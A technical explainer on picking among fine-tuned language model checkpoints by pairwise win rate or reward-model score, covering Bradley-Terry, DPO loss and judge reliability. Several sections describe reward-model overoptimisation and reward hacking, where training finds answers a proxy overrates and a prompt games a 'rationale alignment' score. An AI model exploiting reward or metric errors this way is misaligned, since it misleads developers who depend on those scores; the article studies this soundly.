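# Choosing Among Fine-Tuned Language Models by Pairwise Win Rate Instead of Reward-Model Score

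## The decision and the two ways of making it

To choose a fine-tuned language model by pairwise win rate, developers compare each candidate's answers with those of a fixed comparison model, prompt by prompt, and keep the candidate that wins most often. The main alternative is to score each answer with a separate model, called a reward model, and keep the candidate with the highest average score. Developers have to choose among candidates in almost every fine-tuning project, because a project produces many models and only one or two are kept.

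Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. It usually runs in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. The best-known method for this is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-reward answers more likely.

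### Where the candidates come from

Developers can't determine the best settings for each stage in advance, so they try several. They usually vary the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes this process for the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers tried five learning rates in supervised fine-tuning, reran the best one with a different random seed, and then tried five more learning rates in DPO, producing eleven models before reinforcement learning began.

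For the successor, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute's team also tuned the amount of preference data and put together nine candidate mixtures of prompts by hand. It then started reinforcement learning from two DPO models. One had the best average benchmark score, and the other scored slightly lower but made a better impression in informal testing.

A single run also leaves checkpoints, copies of the model that the developer saves at intervals. The last checkpoint has had the most training, but it is not always the best. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset. Among the 6.9-billion-parameter models, most of the runs with only a weak penalty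 for departing from the starting model did best within the first quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse.

Reinforcement learning also adds noise. In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) saved ten checkpoints from each 1,000-step run on mathematics problems, with three random seeds per set-up. They found that quality could differ sharply even between neighbouring checkpoints. For one model, the last checkpoint solved 17.5% of a standard set of competition problems, while the checkpoint chosen by their selection rule solved 20.2%. On a set of undergraduate problems, the last checkpoint did better, solving 4.8% against 3.8%. The models were very small, with a billion parameters or fewer, and results varied widely between seeds, so these figures show little more than that the last checkpoint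 is not guaranteed to be the best.

Sometimes the last checkpoint is the best. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested four checkpoints from each of three runs on its target tasks. Two of the runs performed best at the final step, 1,396. Choosing by loss on held-out data, a standard method that takes little extra compute, would have selected step 600 for all three.

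Which model is best also depends on what it will be used for. When the Olmo 3 team extended reinforcement learning on its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from 750 steps to 2,300, the model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 72.5 to 78.1. But its win rate fell from 74.2 to 69.1 on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat in which a language model compares answers in pairs. A developer who cares only about mathematics and code can count correct answers, because those tasks have answer keys or test cases. Advice, summaries and explanations have neither, so the developer needs another way to judge them.

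### Terms, and a worked example

A *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, is a language model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. A *candidate* is one of the K fine-tuned policies the developer must choose among. The *reference policy* supplies the answers that the candidates have to beat. Reinforcement learning papers often use the same phrase for the model that training penalises a policy for departing from. That model may or may not be the one the candidates are compared with.

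A *reward model* scores a single answer, and is trained on preference data, which records which of two answers somebody preferred. A *judge* is a person, prompted language model or trained comparison model used to decide which of two answers is better. A *verdict* is the judge's decision on one pair of answers to one prompt, and can be a win, a loss or a tie. The *win rate* is the candidate's average result against the reference policy, with a win counted as 1, a tie as one half and a loss as 0.

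Suppose a developer has eight candidates, four checkpoints from a run with a low learning rate (candidates 1 to 4) and four from a run with a higher one (candidates 5 to 8). The reference policy is the model the developer's users have today. The developer has set aside 500 prompts as a *selection set*, which shares no prompts with the training set or with the set used for the final report on the chosen model. The eight candidates and the reference policy each answer every prompt once, which gives 4,500 answers.

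The reward-model method needs 4,000 scores, one for each candidate's answer to each prompt. The pairwise method needs 4,000 verdicts, because it compares each of those answers only with the reference policy's answer. Without a reference policy, the developer would have to compare every candidate with every other, and eight candidates make 28 pairings, or 14,000 verdicts. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, point to this quadratic growth as the main practical drawback of pairwise comparison.

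### The two formulas

Write $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for the prompts, $y_{k,i}$ for candidate $k$'s answer to prompt $i$, and $y_{0,i}$ for the reference policy's answer. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the candidate's mean reward is

$$\bar r_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x_i,\,y_{k,i}).$$

The win rate uses the verdict $v_{k,i}$ on the pair $(y_{k,i},\,y_{0,i})$, which is 1, ½ or 0:

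$$\hat w_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_{k,i}.$$

If candidate 3 wins on 270 prompts, ties on 40 and loses on 190, its win rate is (270 + 20)/500, or 58%. Both quantities are estimates, because different prompts would give different figures and a policy may answer the same prompt differently each time.

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) define the quantity behind the second estimate as the probability that the candidate's answer is preferred to the reference policy's, averaged over prompts and over the answers each gives. They also prove that any measure that rises with the chance of being preferred, and weights each prompt and answer by how often it occurs, must be a win rate or the average of some other increasing function of that chance. The proof does not determine which function or which reference policy to use.

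### From comparisons to scores

People who supply preference data mostly do not supply scores. They say that one answer is better than another, and the reward model has to infer a number for each. The bridge is nearly always the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised for ranking competitors from the results of their matches and have since derived from several other starting points, a number of which *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) brings together. It assumes that each answer has a strength $s$, and that only the difference in strength matters:

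$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function. Equal strengths give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7. The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33. Under the assumption, strength differences add, so odds multiply, and the odds of A against C are 3.5. This fixes the probability that A beats C at 3.5/4.5, about 0.778, before anyone has compared the two. Real preferences may give a different probability, or even form a cycle in which C usually beats A, which no assignment of strengths can reproduce.

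A developer trains a reward model by adjusting its scores until the differences between them best predict the recorded preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure. Adding ten points to every score changes no predicted preference, so a mean reward of 3.1 is meaningful only in comparison, for example with a mean of 2.8 from the same reward model on the same prompts. Sun (2024) argues in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that, for training purposes, a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. Averaging the scores requires more than the right order, because the mean also depends on the sizes of the gaps between them. A win rate has a natural midpoint of 50%, which means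 the model is level with the reference policy.

If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the scores are right, the two methods are closely related. The score difference between two answers is then the log-odds that one beats the other, so a candidate's mean reward minus the reference policy's mean reward is its average log-odds of winning. The win rate is its average probability of winning.

That small change can reverse a ranking. Suppose candidate 2 scores half a point above the reference answer on all 500 prompts, while candidate 7 scores six points above it on 100 prompts and half a point below it on the other 400. Candidate 7 ranks higher by mean reward, with an average lead of 0.8 against 0.5, but candidate 2 ranks higher by expected win rate, at 62% against 50%. The rankings differ because a larger margin adds almost nothing to the win rate once a win is nearly certain, but counts in full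 toward the mean reward. A developer who wants large gains on a fifth of the prompts has some reason to prefer candidate 7, at least if the six-point leads are real.

Zhang and Ranganath prove that, under the Bradley-Terry model, all these measures have the same best policy when the choice is among all possible policies. The measures may still rank eight imperfect policies differently.

### Form and source

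People who debate reward scores versus win rates often conflate two independent choices. The first is whether to score answers one at a time or compare them in pairs. The second is whether to use the reward model from the developer's training or a judge that played no part in that training.

| | Reward model used in training | Independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answers scored singly | Average the reward model's scores | Have the judge grade each answer alone, then average the grades |
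| Answers compared in pairs | Score both answers with the reward model; the higher score wins | Show the judge both answers; it picks one or declares a tie |

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta's developers chose among several models in each round of training. They first looked at the scores from their latest reward models. As a check, they also scored answers with a more general reward model they had trained on open-source preference data. They then computed win rates against ChatGPT, using first their own reward models and then GPT-4 as the judge.

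The evidence is mixed on whether comparing answers is in itself more accurate than grading them one at a time. Zheng and colleagues expected single grades to miss subtle differences between answers, and a recent test supports this. *PersEvalBench* (2026) contains 403 pairs in which one answer made appropriate use of what the model knew about a user and the other did not. Five language models, grading each answer alone from 1 to 5, gave the right answer a higher grade in 63.0% of pairs and gave equal grades in 35.9%. When the same models saw both answers together, they chose correctly 89.0% of the time. Nearly all the failures of single grading were ties, so the coarse scale probably caused many of them. Reward models seldom produce ties because their scores are continuous.

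*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), by contrast, reports a result that favours absolute scores. When features that appeal to a language-model judge were added without making the answer better, pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases and absolute scores in only 9%. Comparing answers in pairs seems to make a judge more sensitive to small differences, including ones that should not count. Pairwise comparison suits candidates from the same training run, because their answers tend to be similar, but a developer who uses it has to watch for judge errors.

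The source of the judgments matters for a different reason. Training against a reward model also shapes the candidates' mistakes, and the reward model's scores can rise without any improvement in quality. Switching from scores to win rates doesn't fix this. If the developer scores both answers with the training reward model and counts the higher score as the win, the resulting win rate contains no evidence that wasn't already in the scores.

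The Llama 2 developers conceded that their reward models might favour their own model. When GPT-4 was the judge, the model's lead over ChatGPT was smaller, though its win rate was still above 60%. Human raters compared the largest Llama 2 model with ChatGPT on a different, larger set of prompts. It won 36% of the comparisons and tied 31.5%, for a win rate of about 52% with ties counted as half.

A prompted language model is also not independent merely because it is a separate model. In the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, Qwen3 32B graded the open-ended chat answers, and its grades were used as the reward. If the team had then asked Qwen3 32B to compare the finished candidates in pairs, that comparison would have belonged in the left-hand column of the table. The developer with eight candidates faces the same problem. If the training reward model overrates long answers, it gives a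 long-winded candidate both a higher mean reward and a higher win rate, so agreement between the two figures is no reason to believe either.

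## When a reward-model score picks the wrong candidate

Developers often begin with reward-model scores because they are cheap. Meta's team says in *Llama 2* that doing so saved money and let it work faster over five rounds of reinforcement learning. Human raters later judged only the major versions.

To check whether the reward models' scores were reliable enough to use this way, the team had three annotators grade a set of answers on a seven-point scale. The scores agreed well with the grades. The team also looked for signs that the scores were drifting away from human preferences and found none. It suspected that its repeated updates, which included retraining the reward models on new human comparisons, were preventing the drift.

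Other results in the same paper suggest that the reward-model score is less reliable for choosing among similar candidates. When annotators had called one answer significantly better, the helpfulness reward model matched their choice in 80.7% of test pairs. When they saw a negligible difference or were unsure, it matched their choice in only 54.7%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Neighbouring checkpoints mostly produce pairs with small differences. Averaging over many prompts can recover a weak signal from such pairs, but only if the reward model's errors don't all go in the same direction. An average can also hide a decline in one skill. By reading the model's answers, the team found that its third version wrote worse rhyming verse than earlier versions, even though it was better overall.

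OpenAI also used reward-model scores for InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that it trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the developers trained the supervised model for 16 passes through the example answers and chose the final version by its reward-model score on validation prompts. Loss on held-out examples got worse after the first pass, but longer training improved both the reward-model score and human ratings, so the reward-model score was a better guide than the loss. The developers used the same rule to choose checkpoints for two comparison models fine-tuned on the public instruction datasets FLAN and T0.

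For the published results, OpenAI switched to win rates based on human judgments. Raters compared each model's answers with those of the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, which the team chose as the reference policy because its performance was near the middle of the range.

Choosing the supervised model by reward-model score was fairly safe because supervised fine-tuning had not used the reward model. It trained the candidates to imitate people's answers, so it did not reward them for whatever the reward model overrates. Reinforcement learning with the reward model does reward this, so choosing by its score is less safe.

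### Overoptimisation

Training a policy to score higher on an imperfect reward model can keep raising its scores after its answers have stopped improving. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Measuring it with human raters is expensive because they would have to judge many answers at every stage of training.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human labels by using a model instead. They treated the scores of this "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project, as the true measure of answer quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They used 90% of the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised policies against the proxies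 and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

The team tried two ways of optimising. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the reward. For both, the team measured how far the result had moved from the initial policy by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

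This is the average, over answers from the new policy $\pi$, of how much more probable the new policy makes them than the initial policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$ did, on a log scale. It is zero when the policy has not changed. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two simple formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ is the rate at which the improvement wears off. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

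For best-of-n sampling, setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the gain falls to zero at $e\approx2.7$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

Suppose that candidates 5 to 8 are successive checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run, and that $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$. These constants are invented, but they show the problem for someone choosing a checkpoint:

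| Candidate | KL divergence from the initial policy | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 7 | 60 | 1.40 |
| 8 | 150 | −0.03 |

The proxy's score increases with each row of the table, so a developer who chose by that score would pick candidate 8, which is no better than the starting model.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain such a reversal by themselves. If the proxy's score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both vary normally, then each extra point of proxy score predicts an extra

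$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of gold score. With equal variances, that is half a point. The developer would overestimate the improvement, but a higher proxy score would still predict a better answer. As Gao and colleagues point out, a gold score that falls while the proxy score rises must have some other cause. One possibility is that training finds unusual answers that the proxy badly overrates.

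Larger proxies and more preference data both raised the gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Larger policies reached their peak gold scores at about the same point as smaller ones. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. At a given KL divergence, this penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, and its effect on the gold score was much like stopping the run early. So if two candidates come from runs with different penalties, the higher proxy score may come only from the penalty. The team warned that this result might depend heavily on the training settings they used.

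The experiment is four years old and used models from the GPT-3 family. It also used a reward model as the ground truth, which left out the disagreement found among people. Still, later tests have found the same general pattern.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related methods, which train no separate reward model, and used GPT-4 win rates in place of gold scores. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well as the formula. The data are therefore stronger evidence that the win rate rises and then falls than that it follows this particular equation.

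Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used newer models and asked how much the amount of preference data matters. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 labelled pairs. They found that the gain in gold score grows roughly as

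$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Moving further from the initial policy helps until $K$ reaches about $\log M$. Past that point the preference data cannot support further gains, and more optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Extra data raises this ceiling very slowly. By the formula, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about a quarter.

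The Llama 2 team's guess about retraining also has some support. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining the reward model on new human feedback slowed overoptimisation, though each round helped less than the last.

An imperfect reward model does not always produce a peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. That model still ranks the answers perfectly, so choosing by its scores does no harm. The damage comes from errors that favour the kinds of answers that optimisation makes more common.

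Those errors can do damage even without training. The same paper cites a case in which a changed prompt raised a model's score for "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0% by getting the model to mimic the expected vocabulary. Anyone choosing among prompts by that score would have picked the changed one, even though it made the model no more precise at identifying defects, which was the actual task.

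### Large gains on a few prompts

Even a reward model that scores every answer correctly can lead a developer to choose a candidate that loses more comparisons. The two rankings differed for candidates 2 and 7, and a closer pair shows how much such differences depend on the largest scores.

Suppose that the Bradley-Terry model holds. Compared with the reference policy, candidate A gains 5 points on 20% of prompts and loses 0.5 on the rest, while candidate B gains 0.3 on every prompt. Their mean gains are

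$$\text{A: }0.2\times5-0.8\times0.5=0.6,\qquad \text{B: }0.3.$$

The logistic function turns a lead of 5 into a 99.3% chance of winning, a deficit of 0.5 into 37.8%, and a lead of 0.3 into 57.4%. The win rates are therefore

$$\text{A: }0.2\times0.993+0.8\times0.378\approx50.1\%,\qquad \text{B: }57.4\%.$$

A has twice B's mean gain but only ties with the reference policy. In a direct comparison, B would beat A about 55% of the time.

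A's advantage in the mean depends on the exact size of its large leads. If those leads were really 3.5 points instead of 5, the two means would be equal, yet A's win rate would fall only from 50.1% to 49.6%. The mean counts large leads in full, even though preference data measures them least precisely. The weaker answer should win about one comparison in 34 at a lead of 3.5 and one in 149 at a lead of 5, so a reward model needs many comparisons of very unequal answers to learn the difference.

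There are still good reasons to use the mean, and the clearest is probably that it reflects how bad rare failures are. Suppose B's answers were 8 points worse than the reference policy's on 2% of prompts and still 0.3 better on the other 98%. Its mean gain would fall from 0.3 to 0.13, but its win rate would fall only from 57.4% to 56.3%. A win rate counts a disastrous answer as one loss, the same as an answer that loses because it is slightly too long. A developer who chooses by win rate therefore needs a separate check for serious failures.

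Win rate is the better criterion when the developer wants the model that gives the better answer most often, or has reason to distrust the largest scores. Mean reward suits a developer who cares about the size of each gain and has evidence that the reward model measures it. That evidence is harder to get than it may seem, because the Bradley-Terry scale measures how predictably judges prefer one answer, which need not match how much better that answer is. A five-point lead means that judges would choose the answer 99.3% of the time, but they might do so because it saves the user a week of work or because the other answer has an obvious spelling mistake.

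The win-rate ranking also depends on the reference policy. If the developer replaced it with one that scored 3 points higher on every prompt, B's win rate would drop to 6.3% and A's to 20.0%. A would then rank first, because only its large gains could beat the stronger reference. The two mean rewards would still differ by 0.3.

### Which measures the preference data supports

Two conditions lie behind Zhang and Ranganath's proof that any measure of a policy's quality must be a form of win rate.

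The first condition covers the simplest case, in which there is one prompt and the policy and the reference policy each have one possible answer. Here, the measure must rise whenever the policy's answer becomes more likely to be preferred. Without this condition, a policy that wrote only bad answers could score well.

The second condition requires that if a policy answers like policy 1 with probability 70% and like policy 2 with probability 30%, its value is 70% of policy 1's value plus 30% of policy 2's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of reference policies.

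The frequency condition lets one break any comparison down into single prompts and single pairs of answers, and then average the results. The first condition says that each result must be an increasing function $h$ of the chance of being preferred. This gives

$$\phi(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0}\Big[h\big(P(y\text{ beats }y_0\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference policy. If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, $\phi$ is the ordinary win rate.

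Mean reward also fits the formula if the Bradley-Terry model holds. When $h$ is the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the formula gives the candidate's mean reward minus the reference policy's. The reference policy's mean is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the ranking. If real preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model, this justification still holds for win rate but not for mean reward.

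The theorem therefore supports win rate less strongly than the paper's subtitle, "Everything should be understood through win rate", suggests. It rules out some popular measures, such as a model's accuracy at ranking a fixed set of answer pairs, because the policy might almost never write those answers. But it allows mean reward under Bradley-Terry, and it leaves open the choice of $h$, which can decide the ranking. With $h(p)=\log p$, which heavily penalizes likely losses, candidate A scores −0.78 and candidate B scores −0.55, so B ranks first, as it does by win rate. If $h$ is the log-odds instead, A ranks first.

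A developer might also reject the frequency condition. For example, they might insist that a model never fall below a certain standard on medical questions. That rule doesn't average over prompts, and no choice of $h$ can express it. The requirement seems reasonable, but preference data can't supply the standard.

Zhang and Ranganath's result about a shared optimum does not settle the order of A and B either. Under Bradley-Terry, the best possible policy always gives the strongest answer to each prompt, so it ranks first whatever $h$ is. Real candidates gain on some prompts and lose on others, and $h$ determines how the gains weigh against the losses. A policy that combined A's answers on the 20% of prompts where A excels with B's answers on the rest would beat both by either measure, with a mean gain of 1.24 and a win rate of about 66%, but the developer does not have that policy as an option.

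### Why the training objective is a poor guide

A developer might avoid the comparison by keeping the candidate trained with the best objective or the one with the lowest loss. Zhang and Ranganath's experiments give little support to choosing by objective. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8b, a small open language model, on two public collections of conversations, one from OpenAssistant and one from Anthropic. For each collection, they trained a judge whose preferences they treated as the true ones. They used the judge to relabel the training data and later to measure each fine-tuned model's win rate against the model it had started from.

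Their reinforcement learning runs combined three choices of $h$, four penalty strengths and three sources of training preferences (the true judge, an imperfect judge or a Bradley-Terry reward model), for a total of 36 settings per dataset. Win rates ranged from 34% to 70% on the Anthropic data and from 44% to 67% on the OpenAssistant data. In 19 of the 72 settings, the trained policy lost to its own starting point more often than it won.

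No choice of $h$ did best throughout, and training on the true judge's preferences brought no reliable advantage over training on estimates of them. A run's success in reducing its own training loss predicted its win rate much better than any of these design choices did. Zhang and Ranganath suggest running several random seeds, since the difficulty seems to be in the optimisation. The models were small and the "true" preferences came from a trained judge, so the exact figures may not apply to large models. But even for large models, a sound objective probably doesn't guarantee a good candidate, so the developer has to test what the run produced.

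Loss on validation data is a particularly poor guide in DPO. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the DPO loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is now the strength of the penalty for moving away from the initial policy. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. It ignores every answer outside the recorded pair.

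Suppose the initial policy gives a good answer 40% of the time, a mediocre one 40% of the time and a terrible one 20% of the time, and the dataset compares only the good answer with the mediocre one. After training, the policy gives the good answer 20% of the time, the mediocre one 2% and the terrible one 78%. The good answer is now ten times as likely as the mediocre one instead of equally likely, so with $\beta=1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.10. But the policy now usually gives the terrible answer. If better answers always win and identical answers tie, its win rate against the initial policy is about 25%.

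Zhang and Ranganath show that generating new answers with the current policy during training would not fully solve the problem. The loss measures how closely the preferences implied by the policy match the recorded ones, rather than how often the policy's answers win. They think this explains why some developers stop DPO after one pass through the data, well before any sign of overfitting, and why others choose checkpoints by win rate. The loss in supervised fine-tuning has a similar weakness, which fits OpenAI's experience with InstructGPT.

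### Evidence that reward models rank well

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence for reward-model scores. It tests how well automatic judges rank whole systems, which is closer to choosing a candidate than the usual test of picking the better of two answers. A judge that makes few mistakes overall can still misplace a system if its mistakes all favour that system.

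The researchers collected answers from 63 systems to the same 500 difficult prompts. Eight reward models and ten general language models scored the answers. Each general model used four methods of judging, and the researchers counted each method as a separate judge, for a total of 48. They compared each judge's ranking of the systems with a human ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. The human ranking covered 59 of the systems.

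The comparison uses Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that appear in the same order in two rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical. A tau of 0.82 means about 91% of pairs are in the same order.

The best result was 0.827, from Qwen2.5-72B, a general language model that graded answers one at a time. Close behind, at 0.823, came URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, a reward model with about a ninth as many parameters. Averaging the reward models' scores also ranked the systems slightly better, in most cases, than converting the same scores to wins and losses:

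| Reward model | Tau using mean score | Tau using win rate |
|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.816 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.800 | 0.762 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.786 | 0.780 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 0.757 | 0.765 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.731 | 0.717 |
| InternLM2-20B | 0.728 | 0.716 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 0.716 | 0.712 |
| Eurus-7B | 0.641 | 0.629 |

The win rates here are against all the other systems, not a single reference policy. Most of the differences are tiny, and among the language-model judges, how the scores were combined had no significant effect. Still, one might have expected win rates to match the human ranking better, because that ranking came from a Bradley-Terry analysis of wins and losses. Choosing a good reward model mattered far more than choosing between the columns.

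The study also tested a method very close to pairwise comparison, in which the language model judge compared each answer with GPT-4's answer to the same prompt. This was one of four judging methods, and its average tau was 0.71, against 0.75 when the judge graded each answer from 0 to 100. GPT-4o was an exception and ranked the systems best when it compared answers. So pairwise comparison is not always better than grading, even with judges that took no part in training.

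Gera and colleagues did not test the case that worried Gao and colleagues. They do not report which reward models the systems' developers had trained against. Many of the systems came from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which are unlikely to have used any of the eight public reward models in the table. The results show that a good reward model can rank policies that have not learned to exploit it, but they provide little evidence about how well it would rank checkpoints from a run that used it for rewards.

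The systems also differed far more than most candidates do, ranging from 2-billion-parameter models to the leading commercial models of mid-2024. Many of those pairs would have been easy to order, whereas nearly all the pairs among eight checkpoints from two runs are hard to order.

A high tau also doesn't ensure that a judge ranks the best model first, which is all that matters to a developer who will keep only one. Most judges in the study strongly overrated Athene-70B and often put it first. GPT-4-0613, an older version of GPT-4, was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. A developer who relied on several of these judges might not have noticed such errors, because the judges tended to favour the same systems.

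Replacing the reward model with a language-model judge can also produce a wrong ranking, depending on the judge. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had five recent language models judge 4,000 comparisons among nine systems and compared the resulting rankings with human votes. Two of the judges reached a tau of 0.889, misordering two of the 36 pairs of systems. Two others reached 0.667, with six misordered pairs, and the last reached only 0.167, with 15. Two low-cost models agreed with people more closely than two larger ones from Anthropic, so size and price did not help identify the better judges. A majority vote of all five reached 0.778, worse than either of the two best judges alone.

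## Setting up the comparison: reference policy, prompts, answer order and ties

Two developers can give the same candidates to the same judge and still keep different ones, because a win rate also depends on the prompts, the opponent and the rule for ties. A developer should settle all three before seeing any verdicts, because anyone who tries several settings first can easily pick the one that favours the candidate they already liked.

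### The procedure

1. Choose the selection set and leave it alone. Its mix of prompts should match what users ask for, because each kind of prompt counts in proportion to its share of the set.
2. Fix the sampling settings, such as the temperature (which controls how random the answers are), the length limit and any standing instructions. These should be the settings the chosen model will have in use, and they should be the same for every candidate.
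3. Have each candidate and the reference policy answer every prompt once, and store the answers. All the candidates should face the same stored reference answers, so that an unusually good or bad one affects them all.
4. Remove the models' names. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) does this for its 20 judge models so that they can't go by a model's identity, and also sets every judge's temperature to zero.
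5. Show the judge each pair twice, with the answers in the opposite order the second time, because many judges favour one position. For eight candidates and 500 prompts, this takes 8,000 calls to the judge.
6. Combine the two results into one verdict. Under the simplest rule, an answer wins if the judge picks it both times, and the pair ties if the judge changes its pick.
7. Average the verdicts for each candidate to get its win rate, and keep the separate counts of wins, ties and losses as well.

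Even a small comparison can be useful. *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) describes fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 4,000 examples. After each pass through the data, the developers compared the model's answers on 100 held-out prompts with GPT-4-Turbo's, and they kept the checkpoint with the highest length-adjusted win rate. That checkpoint, from pass 11, scored 29.77% on AlpacaEval, while the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, from pass 2, scored 16.5%. The gap is large, though some of it may reflect the grader's preferences, because the selection test and AlpacaEval used the same grader.

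The prompts also need to bring out differences between the models. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, recommend prompts that draw answers of widely varying quality. If all the models answer a prompt well, or all answer it badly, the judge has little basis for choosing between them. A developer should still be careful about deleting such prompts after seeing the candidates' answers, since the win rate would then measure performance on a different mix of requests from the one users make.

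A judge that does well on a standard test may still be poor at comparing candidates from the same training run. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had judges pick the best of ten answers written by the same model. Two versions of one judge, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, differed by only four points on RewardBench, a standard test that pairs answers from different models. On the ten-answer test, the larger version achieved about 18% of the possible improvement over the model's default answer, and the smaller one about 4%. Zhou and colleagues think superficial features such as formatting help a judge more when the answers come from different models.

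### Choosing the opponent

The choice of opponent determines what the win rate measures.

| Opponent | What the win rate measures | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | How much fine-tuning has improved the answers | After successful training, most candidates win nearly every time |
| The current production model | Whether users would gain from a switch | It separates the candidates poorly if they are all far better or far worse |
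| The previous checkpoint | Whether the latest stretch of training helped | Each checkpoint faces a different opponent |
| A strong outside model | How close the candidates are to a leading system | Most candidates may lose nearly every time |
| Every other candidate | How each candidate stands within the pool | Eight candidates need 14,000 verdicts instead of 4,000 |

Some arithmetic shows why a weak opponent is a problem. Suppose that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that two candidates have strengths of 0.5 and 0.7 on every prompt. Against a reference policy with a strength of 0, their win rates are

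$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5}}=62.2\%\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.7}}=66.8\%.$$

Against a reference policy with a strength of −3, the candidates' win rates are 97.1% and 97.6%. The better candidate would still beat the other in 55.0% of direct comparisons, but the gap between their win rates has shrunk from 4.6 points to half a point. On 500 prompts, that is a difference of fewer than three wins instead of about 23.

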